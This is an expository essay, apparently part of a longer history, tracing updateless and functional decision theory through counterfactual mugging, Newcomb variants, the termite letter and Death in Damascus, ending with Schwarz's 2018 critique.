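TDT still fails to recommend some acts that an agent would have wanted to commit to. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard example. A trustworthy superintelligence called Omega tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

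Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: $0

If you knew about the game in advance, you would want to be a person who pays, and you could make sure of it by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you learn about the game only after the coin has landed, when paying can't get you anything. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all parallel universes, to rule out the possibility that another version of you might collect the prize in one of them.

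CDT and EDT both advise you to refuse. So does TDT, because the coin toss doesn't depend on your decision. A timeless agent takes tails as given and, comparing her two outputs, finds that paying costs $100 and changes nothing else she cares about. The hitchhiker's rescue was different because it depended on what the driver expected her to do. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory left problems open and wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them.

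Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. The slogan doesn't settle this, because people who pay do better on average, but anyone Omega actually asks for money would be richer if she refused. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging records Yudkowsky's view that most people say yes if Omega regularly asks such questions. That is plausible, but if the game repeats, paying today may bring $10,000 tomorrow, so even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to pay.

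One of Nesov's readers proposed a more everyday version. A lottery company is selling its last two tickets on your street, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Another reader said yes, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But Bob is a friend who did you a favour, and you may want him to do it again, so this case, like the hitchhiker's, mixes rationality with decency.

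A third reader defended paying Omega by arguing that if you want to be someone who does X in situation Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". This argument infers that an act is rational from the fact that the disposition to do it is desirable, an inference Gauthier had tried to defend and Parfit had rejected. Dai's theory makes the same inference but doesn't require the agent to adopt any disposition beforehand.

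### Updateless decision theory

Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), although *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use that name. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm receives an input, X, containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must return an output, Y. Dai treats the whole universe as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places. For each possible Y, the AI works out what would happen in the universe if its algorithm returned Y whenever it received X. If the AI is unsure which program describes the universe, it weights the possibilities by its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations.

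Unusually, those weights never change. Someone who learns that a coin has landed tails would ordinarily set the probability of heads to zero and scale up the rest, but Dai's agent leaves heads at 50%. She can usually ignore the worlds in which she observes something else, because what she does now makes no difference there. But if someone in one of those worlds is predicting what she would do in this one, her choice can make a difference there, so she has to take that world into account.

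That is enough to make her pay Omega. In Dai's version she starts with $100. If she is disposed to pay, she ends up with $0 when Omega asks for the money and $10,100 when the coin lands the other way, an average of $5,050. If she is disposed to refuse, she keeps her $100 either way, so being disposed to pay is better on average by Nesov's $4,950.

In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised rule as a formula:

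EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible complete history of the world, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M(f, E) is the probability, judged in advance, that E would happen if the agent followed f. For each policy, she adds up M(f, E)U(E) over all possible histories. She finds the policy f* with the highest total and, when she observes X, does f*(X). She uses her observation only to determine which of the policy's instructions applies, not to choose the policy.

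Dai showed that an agent who never updates her prior can still respond sensibly to evidence. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red. A scoring rule that rewards honest estimates gives her more points the more probability she assigned to the colour that comes up. Her best policy is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. After one red ball has been drawn, she says 4/9, as an agent who updated would.

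The updating and updateless agents agree because an answer given after a particular series of draws affects the score only in worlds where that series occurs. The updateless agent can therefore choose the best answer for each series separately, and it will be the same answer she would reach by updating. In counterfactual mugging, what she does on tails also determines what she receives on heads, so the best policy includes an act on tails that leaves her worse off in that situation.

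Yudkowsky called UDT "even stranger" than his own theory. As he understood it, an updateless agent would give weight even to universes she knows to be logically impossible, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3 instead of 1. This matters if Omega bets on a digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. An agent who was unsure of the digit in advance may want to commit to paying, just as she would with a coin. But to follow that policy after calculating the digit, she must consider what would have happened if arithmetic had been different.

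### Copies that must choose differently

The 2009 version of updateless decision theory chose an output only for the input the agent had received, rather than a policy covering every possible input. Dai had assumed that good policies would result anyway, because the agent considered how its choice was connected with those of its other copies. In 2010 Dai found a simple case in which this assumption was false.

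Omega tells you that it has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. You are number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing if they choose the same letter.

Suppose copy 1 is choosing between A and B under the 2009 rule. She has to work out what her choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry either option is worth $10. Either way, she has no reason to prefer one letter, so she might as well pick A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also pick A, in which case both get nothing.

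The revised agent sets her own number aside at first and compares the four possible policies.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so copy 1 needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first one on the list. Copy 2 runs the same program, so she picks the same policy. Each then looks at her number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B. A participant in a 2024 discussion of *UDT1.01* described the earlier agent as acting independently "instead of teaming up with its alternate selves".

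The repair depends on the copies sharing a program. Two agents with different programs might both see that the last two policies are best but break the tie differently. One of Dai's readers pointed out that if Omega labelled the agents with a spade and a club instead of numbers, they might not put the labels in the same order. Dai accepted that the method was straightforward only when all the agents had the same code and preferences.

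### The sense in which UDT is optimal

In a discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai recalled that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance. It seemed to deal at once with Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins, and puzzles about how to reason when there may be several copies of oneself. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the optimal agent is the one whose policy is best as estimated by its prior. UDT tells an agent to follow that policy, so no other theory can do better by this standard.

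This is nearly true by definition, but it has a useful consequence. Before she makes any observations, an updateless agent never has a reason to pay for a contract, a notary or a drug that would only make her later follow a policy she could follow anyway. CDT and EDT agents sometimes have such a reason, as the hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging show.

The claim holds only if the agent's rewards depend on what she would do and not on how she decides to do it. Yudkowsky had similarly limited his claims for TDT to what he called decision-determined problems, in which the outcome depends only on the kind of decision the agent makes, "being the person that she is". He imagined an agent called Gloria who works out what happens to each kind of decider and then makes the decision of the most successful kind. A causal decision theorist who expected such problems and could make binding resolutions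 would resolve to do whatever Gloria would do.

Even that resolution would be incomplete. In his reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky considered a causal agent who can rewrite her own code at seven in the morning. She would switch to TDT or UDT for predictions that her new code can influence. But if a predictor had examined her before seven, changing her code couldn't affect its prediction, so she would keep using CDT for that case. The argument that causal agents would choose to become timeless or updateless ones therefore supports only a partial conversion.

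UDT's advice also depends heavily on the agent's prior. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

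Other readers objected that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. But an updateless agent isn't supposed to change her probabilities when that happens. If she goes back to what she believed before she had heard of either being, she has to consider No-mega. If she starts from what she knows now, the coin has already landed tails and paying loses $100. Nesov's figure of $4,950 assumes she knows about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed. An ideal agent might have a single original prior that settles which beliefs to start from, but it is much less clear what a human should use.

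Following a policy that was optimal in advance also doesn't help the person who loses. When Omega asks for the money, she knows that the coin has landed tails, and an agent who refuses will leave with $100 more than she does. UDT's defenders can say that she followed the best policy and was unlucky, like someone who made a good bet and lost. Critics can reply that she can still keep her money, while a gambler who has lost usually has to pay. In William MacAskill's later Bomb case, an agent who follows such a policy loses her life rather than $100.

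The guarantee doesn't extend to problems where other agents also reason about how she decides. A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gave an example that caused trouble for TDT. Two TDT programs are waiting to play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and you may submit a third program. Each program may face either of the other two. The TDT programs know what code you submitted but can't tell which opponent they have. Mutual cooperation earns 5 points each and mutual defection earns 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

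If you submit a program that runs CDT, it will defect. Each TDT program is equally likely to face your program or its twin, so cooperating yields an expected 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 points, while defecting yields 1. Both TDT programs therefore cooperate, and yours gets 6 points against whichever it meets. If you had submitted a TDT program, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got only 5, so even an agent who follows TDT would do better to submit a CDT program.

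Yudkowsky answered that his theory wasn't meant for problems like this example, because the TDT programs were responding to how your program reasons as well as to what it does. He also wondered whether the TDT programs might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to discourage people from doing so. But then you might submit one anyway, expecting them to give in. He had no general account of which side should set its policy first, and the same question later arose for updateless agents that threaten each other.

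## Functional decision theory, 2017 to 2020

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory first appeared in forum posts and a long institute paper. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a successor, functional decision theory (FDT), in the terms academic philosophers use. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Under FDT, an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would yield the best outcome. She chooses for every place where the function runs, as in timeless decision theory, and doesn't rule out worlds because of what she has observed, as in updateless decision theory.

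### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares reuse Yudkowsky's example of two distant calculators, this time adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it, as these calculators do. The machines don't have to be perfect, since the chance that a cosmic ray corrupts one display only weakens the inference from one to the other.

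Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the sum. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

An accurate predictor is related to an agent roughly as one calculator is to another doing the same sum. The predictor need not run the agent's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares allow it to look her up in an appointment book, as long as the entries reliably match what she decides. But they also describe a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A blue-eyed follower of FDT sees that this prediction doesn't depend on her decision function,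 so she takes both boxes.

Realistic predictors may be closer to this than to the calculators. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes predictors that need no new technology. They use statistical patterns in people's measurements and histories, and they are right often enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal argues that taking both is rational in such cases. A follower of FDT has to agree if the patterns don't depend on how she reasons, and she will do worse on average than people who take one box. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes into the box, so even CDT would recommend one box. If Neal is right on both counts, FDT and CDT disagree about fewer possible predictors than the thought experiments suggest.

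### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in matching form:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

Here x is what the agent has observed, and P gives her probabilities. In FDT these cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so P includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. G is a graph of what depends on what, which includes only causal dependence in CDT but adds logical dependence in FDT. V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | …) is its expected value under the stated conditions, and argmaxₐ picks the act a with the highest expected value.

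The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model that stands for FDT's output given her probabilities, her graph and her observations. The "do" operation sets this variable to a and recalculates everything that depends on it. The formula therefore refers to itself, but this is harmless because an agent can have a variable for the output of her own calculation before she knows what the output is. Explaining where the graph G comes from is harder. A function can return only what it does return, so all but one of the agent's hypotheticals are counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. Nobody has a general account of how to evaluate them.

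When a CDT agent considers a different act, she imagines her body doing something else while the function that produced the act stays the same. An FDT agent imagines that function returning a different output, which changes both her act and every accurate prediction of it.

A causal agent who observes x discards the worlds in which she would have observed something else, whereas a functional agent keeps them. The functional agent's observation determines which variable she intervenes on. If she observes x, it is the output of her function given x, and if she observes y, it is the output given y. This is much as an updateless agent's observation determines which of her policy's instructions applies.

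All three theories give an act the same value when it is correlated only with things it causes, as in everyday choices. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer the agent to choose a whole policy rather than an act for one observation. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents, such as Dai's puzzle about numbered copies that must choose different letters.

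### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares use the name Fiona for an agent who follows functional decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the closed box is 99% likely to be full if she sets the output of her function to "one box", and 1% likely if she sets it to "two boxes". She therefore calculates the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

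Fiona relies on the correlation between her act and the contents of the box because the prediction depends on the function she is running, whereas an evidential agent would rely on it regardless of the explanation.

An agent who follows functional decision theory doesn't change her mind at the last moment, even though she is almost certain that she will take one box and therefore 99% sure that the box is full. To consider taking the other $1,000 as well, she has to imagine her decision function returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her decision changing while a good prediction of it stays the same, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

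The smoking lesion takes more setting up. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it mildly dislike smoking. That gives two decision functions, one for each set of preferences, and Fiona can't tell which is hers. Take the function for someone who likes smoking, and let p be the probability that Fiona has the lesion. If she has it, this function controls what she does, and she has a 1% chance of escaping a fatal cancer whatever it returns. If she doesn't have it, the other function is in control and this one's output changes nothing. Writing K for what she can expect in that case:

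Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × K

Abstain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × K

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so Fiona smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently smoke and take one box, but Fiona does both by following a single formula.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on this success. The problem is contrived because the agent must choose without knowing whether she likes smoking. It is also unfair to EDT, since if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

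It can also be unclear whether a fact about the agent is like a prediction or like a lesion. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them, but you don't want to die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares take a psychopath to be someone disposed to act in certain ways, so whether you are one depends on your decision function, and under FDT you shouldn't press. They acknowledge that psychopathy could instead be a condition that affects what people do without going through their reasoning. It would then be like a lesion, and the formula doesn't determine which description is right.

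### Two transparent boxes

FDT's advice is most surprising in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The first box contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full before she chooses.

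The words in italics keep the problem consistent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that if the predictor simply forecast whether she would take one box, she could make it wrong every time by taking one box only when the million was missing. Forecasting how she would respond to one particular sight avoids this.

CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. The agent can see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about what the second box contains, and she is comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. A good predictor can foresee this reasoning, so followers of either theory nearly always find the second box empty.

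Fiona sets the output of her function for the case where she sees a full box. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and she takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty, her two options are worth:

Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She therefore leaves the $1,000, although she can see that taking it would make her richer. (Yudkowsky and Soares print part of the second sum as "$110,00", where it should be $10,010.)

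Fiona gets this result only because she doesn't condition on what she sees. When she imagines taking both boxes, she has to imagine that the full box in front of her is probably empty. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give for this case includes the condition that the box is full, but their calculation leaves it out. Had they included it, taking both boxes would have been worth $1,001,000, since the box could then be full only if the predictor had made a mistake, and Fiona would have taken both.

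Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks odd, but point out that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with the rescue in place of the million and the driver's fee in place of the $1,000. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay, while the most common view about the transparent boxes is that one should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, which they had used to support FDT.

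### The termite letter

The transparent boxes separate FDT from both older theories, but they don't show that FDT avoids EDT's mistakes. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the smoking lesion with a case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein had published in 2015 under the name XOR blackmail. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a particular letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains this condition, and must decide whether to pay.

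An evidential agent pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that there are no termites and refusing would mean that there are. She would much rather learn that she has lost $1,000 than $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly.

Fiona compares what happens to each kind of homeowner. Soares sets out the possibilities in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With a perfect predictor they are:

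| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay if she got the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Being willing to pay doesn't make termites any less likely. It changes only which homeowners receive the letter. If one house in a hundred has termites, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would refuse lose $10,000. So Fiona refuses. (Levinstein and Soares charge payers the $1,000 even when no letter arrives, which exaggerates the difference but doesn't change the verdict.)

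CDT also recommends refusing, because whether there are termites was settled before the letter came. But the two agents disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites, receives the letter and refuses. The causal agent says that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Fiona says that if she had paid, she would never have received the letter.

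Soares's correspondent argued that although it is best in advance to plan never to pay, it is best to pay once you have the letter. Soares replied that paying never affects whether there are termites, so someone who pays is "basically just burning $1000". This seems right, and it makes the letter a stronger case against EDT than the smoking lesion. But the letter isn't a very good example of blackmail. Yudkowsky objects to calling it blackmail in *termite dilemma*, where his version of the letter states that the predictor didn't put the termites there.

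### Death in Damascus

The corresponding case against CDT is an old story that Gibbard and Harper had turned into a decision problem. In Levinstein and Soares's version, you meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death chose his city yesterday, based on a perfect prediction of where you would be. You die if you are in the same city as Death, and you value your life at $1,000.

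A causal agent has trouble deciding. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she concludes that Death will be there, and since her act can't change that, she prefers to flee to Aleppo. But if she then expects to flee, she concludes that Death will be in Aleppo and prefers to stay. For example, if she is 90% confident that she will stay, she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899.

Joyce proposed that the agent keep revising s, her probability of staying, until neither option looks better. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − s) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × s − $1, so the two are equal when s = 0.5005. Joyce holds that she may then do either, which means she may pay $1 to flee to a city where she is certain to die.

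Fiona stays. If her function returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, so she would die anyway and also lose the dollar.

Levinstein and Soares also describe a variation, due to Arif Ahmed, in which the mistake is much more serious than losing a dollar. Fleeing is now free, and someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death knows whether you will buy it but can't predict how it will land. Using it to choose a city raises your chance of surviving from zero to 50%. On the versions of CDT they consider, you shouldn't buy it. Whatever you believe about where Death is, at least one city appears to offer a 50% chance of survival or better. If survival is worth $1,000, going there seems to be worth at least $500, while using the coin is worth $499 after you pay for it.

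Soares's correspondent objected that such problems may be impossible for an agent who is rational in the game theorist's sense. Game theory usually assumes that people have correct expectations and respond to them in the best way, and a causal agent can't do both when Death always finds her. Soares answered that the objection assumes CDT's idea of the best response. If an agent instead imagines Death's prediction changing along with her decision, she can expect to meet him in Damascus and still see staying there as her best option.

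### Dominance without a fixed prediction

Levinstein and Soares also constructed a case in which, they argue, the best act is one that CDT treats as dominated. Death on Olympus adds a third option, a climb up Mount Olympus that costs $1,001. If you meet Death there, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you. Going to Aleppo is free, and escaping Death is worth $1,000. The payoffs in dollars are:

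| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, climbing is worse than either alternative, so a causal agent won't climb. She goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, and Death meets her there. Fiona considers only the cells in which Death is where she is. These are worth 0 for Aleppo, 0 for Damascus and 500 for climbing, so she climbs.

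Yudkowsky and Soares had already proposed a definition of dominance that suits this way of thinking. One act dominates another if switching the output of the agent's function to the first act is sometimes better and never worse, *holding constant all relevant subjunctive dependencies*. This definition holds fixed the match between the prediction and the decision, rather than the prediction itself. They compare changing the decision while keeping the prediction to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays the same.

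Under FDT's dominance principle, one-boxing dominates two-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. This is less clear with a 99% predictor, because one-boxing is then better on average but not in every case. If the predictor makes a mistake, the agent gets $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and nothing for taking one. The principle therefore can't replace the expected-utility calculation when the predictor is fallible. Its main use is to support the reply that dominance isn't neutral between the theories.

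The Damascus cases don't show that FDT is better than EDT, which also recommends staying, buying the coin and climbing Olympus. Levinstein and Soares rely on the termite letter to rule out EDT, so their argument that FDT is the best theory depends on both sets of cases.

### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two further arguments for leaving the visible $1,000, though they think both are persuasive because FDT's followers usually end up richer. One is about precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a later act. Causal and evidential agents who knew they were going to face the transparent boxes would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to do that, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done it. Fiona, like an updateless agent, gets the same result without binding herself.

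Some people reason like this without having read any decision theory. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class reasoned as EDT recommends. The rest thought that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there, and many of them accepted that the same reasoning supported leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

But this argument, like Gauthier's, depends on inferring that an act is rational because committing to it is valuable, and Parfit's objection applies here too. A causal agent can consistently approve of binding herself in advance, since that can lead the predictor to fill the box, and still refuse to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million, since leaving it can't affect what the predictor has already done.

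Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent who follows the correct decision theory to choose to keep following it. CDT fails that test. As Yudkowsky noted in 2009, a causal agent who could rewrite herself would keep CDT only for predictions already made. Joyce and another philosopher, Simon Burgess, accept this result and regard the inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer not to call a theory rational if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it as soon as they can.

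In the MIRI exchange, Soares acknowledged that this criticism has limits, because CDT is internally consistent and no argument could make a true causal agent want to use another theory for problems that began in her past. Soares thought the criticism could still persuade people, who aren't true causal agents and may give up CDT if its results seem bad enough. It is therefore an argument for people who haven't settled on a theory, and it will persuade them only if they find it arbitrary to treat a prediction made yesterday differently from one due tomorrow.

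### The argument from the value of information

The other argument starts from the common idea in economics that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it. But an evidential agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay not to see what is inside them.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) give a precise example of this in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. The experimenters will show you what is in the closed box unless you pay them $1. A reliable predictor has filled the box only if it predicted that you would end up taking that box alone. If you look, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever you see, so the closed box will probably be empty. If you pay not to look, EDT recommends taking only the closed box, which will probably be full. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking is worth $11,000 on average, and paying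 not to look is worth $989,999.

Fiona wouldn't pay, because she takes one box whether or not she sees the million. A causal agent wouldn't pay either, because it takes both boxes regardless. So in this case the argument counts against EDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved, within a standard theory of choice, a version of the commonplace that you should never turn down free information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows that a common version of the proof fails in a similar Newcomb case. Suppose you are convinced that you will refuse to look and will take one box, so you are almost certain that the closed box is full. The proof calculates the value of looking from your present probabilities for what you would see, and assumes that you would then choose the best act. This makes looking worth almost $1,001,000, which is clearly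 wrong, because if you were someone who looked and then took both boxes, the million probably wouldn't be there.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT never assign negative value to information, but that can't be true without exception. If a predictor gave $1,000,000 only to people who would refuse to look in a box, looking would be costly under any theory that takes the prediction into account, including FDT. FDT's followers do avoid paying to stay ignorant merely to stop themselves from making a worse choice later.

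Isaacs and Levinstein think that paying for a blindfold can be reasonable for someone who expects to choose badly once she sees the money. They give another case, in which the evidential agent pays and gets nothing except better news. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin, and will free their prisoner if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds, and a light flashes in each. It matches the coin 90% of the time, with green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light flash red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

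He sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, his first-round light may have been red, whether he is seeing it now or has already moved on to the second round. The second light is meaningless in that case, so the chance of torture is still 90%. Or he may have seen green in the first round and red in the second, which cancel out and leave the chance at 50%. His overall estimate is somewhere in between, so an evidential agent who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar, since nothing he does affects the coin.

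Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this reasoning depends on a disputed view about what someone can learn from a red light when he doesn't know which round it is. If they are right to hold it, the case shows that David Lewis's objection to EDT, that it recommends managing the news instead of improving the situation, doesn't apply to FDT. A theory can therefore recommend one box in Newcomb's problem without having that fault.

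### Functional and updateless are different properties

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, so it isn't obvious which difference produces a given verdict. Decision theorists also still lack a shared modelling language, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes. MacDermott and colleagues separated the two differences by adding a node for the agent's decision rule to the causal graph, alongside the node for her act.

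They then classified theories along two axes. On the first, an "updateful" theory evaluates acts given what the agent has observed, while an "updateless" one evaluates decision rules without conditioning on observations. On the second, a theory is evidential if it conditions on the act or rule, causal if it intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and functional if it intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. This gives six combinations. In the table, U is utility, "seen" is what the agent has observed, and "rule" is her whole decision rule.

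| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U \| act, seen) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U \| do(act), seen), physical graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U \| do(act), seen), logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U \| rule) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
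| Updateless CDT | E(U \| do(rule)), physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | E(U \| do(rule)), logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

FDT's strangest verdict, leaving a visible $1,000 behind, comes from not updating on what the agent sees, rather than from functions or logical dependence. All three updateless theories give this verdict, and all three updateful ones reject it. An agent could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about calculators and still take both transparent boxes if she updated on seeing the million.

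Logical dependence matters when the agent faces her twin. The two share source code, which gives them the same decision rule. An updateless causal agent imagines physically changing her own rule while her twin's stays the same, so she defects. A functional agent imagines the shared code producing a different rule in both of them, so she cooperates.

The table's one-boxing verdicts for updateless CDT assume that the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. If the predictor worked from her source code, or from the state of the world before she was born, changing her rule would not affect the prediction, just as it does not affect her twin. Meacham had made a similar point about a causal agent who binds herself too late. A functional agent still takes one box in these cases, as long as the prediction depends on her function.

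Updateless EDT is a more serious rival, because it gives the same advice as FDT in all three problems. It also advises against paying the sender of the termite letter, since people whose rule is to pay lose more money on average and are no less likely to have termites. An agent can apply it using ordinary correlations between people's decision rules and how they fare, without knowing what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues found that it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and they judged it "probably an adequate substitute".

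## Whether functional decision theory is well defined, 2018 to 2026

MacDermott and colleagues could compare the theories neatly because each problem came with its logical graph already drawn. In the twin case, arrows ran from the twins' shared source code to both of their choices. An agent who follows FDT in real life has to draw the graph herself, which means working out what would change if her decision function returned a different output.

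Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that nobody has a general method for working out what depends on a function's output. Researchers can often find out what causes what by experiment, such as by giving a drug to patients picked at random, and Pearl had explained how to turn such findings into a causal graph. But no experiment can vary a function's output for a given input, because that output is always the same. Yudkowsky and Soares called the lack of a method "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", although elsewhere in the paper they called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares conceded that a complete version of FDT would also need an account of when two algorithms are similar, but they thought they could solve the classic problems without one.

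### What follows from an impossible output

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and in 2018 Schwarz published his reasons for thinking the theory wrong. One complaint was that the paper didn't keep to a single definition of the theory. Sometimes Yudkowsky and Soares ask what would happen if the agent took one box, and sometimes what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent sees two transparent boxes and the second is empty. If she took only that box, she would get nothing, in the ordinary sense of "would". She would find a million dollars in it only in the sense given by the second question, about what FDT recommends. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to define the theory by that question and drop the other.

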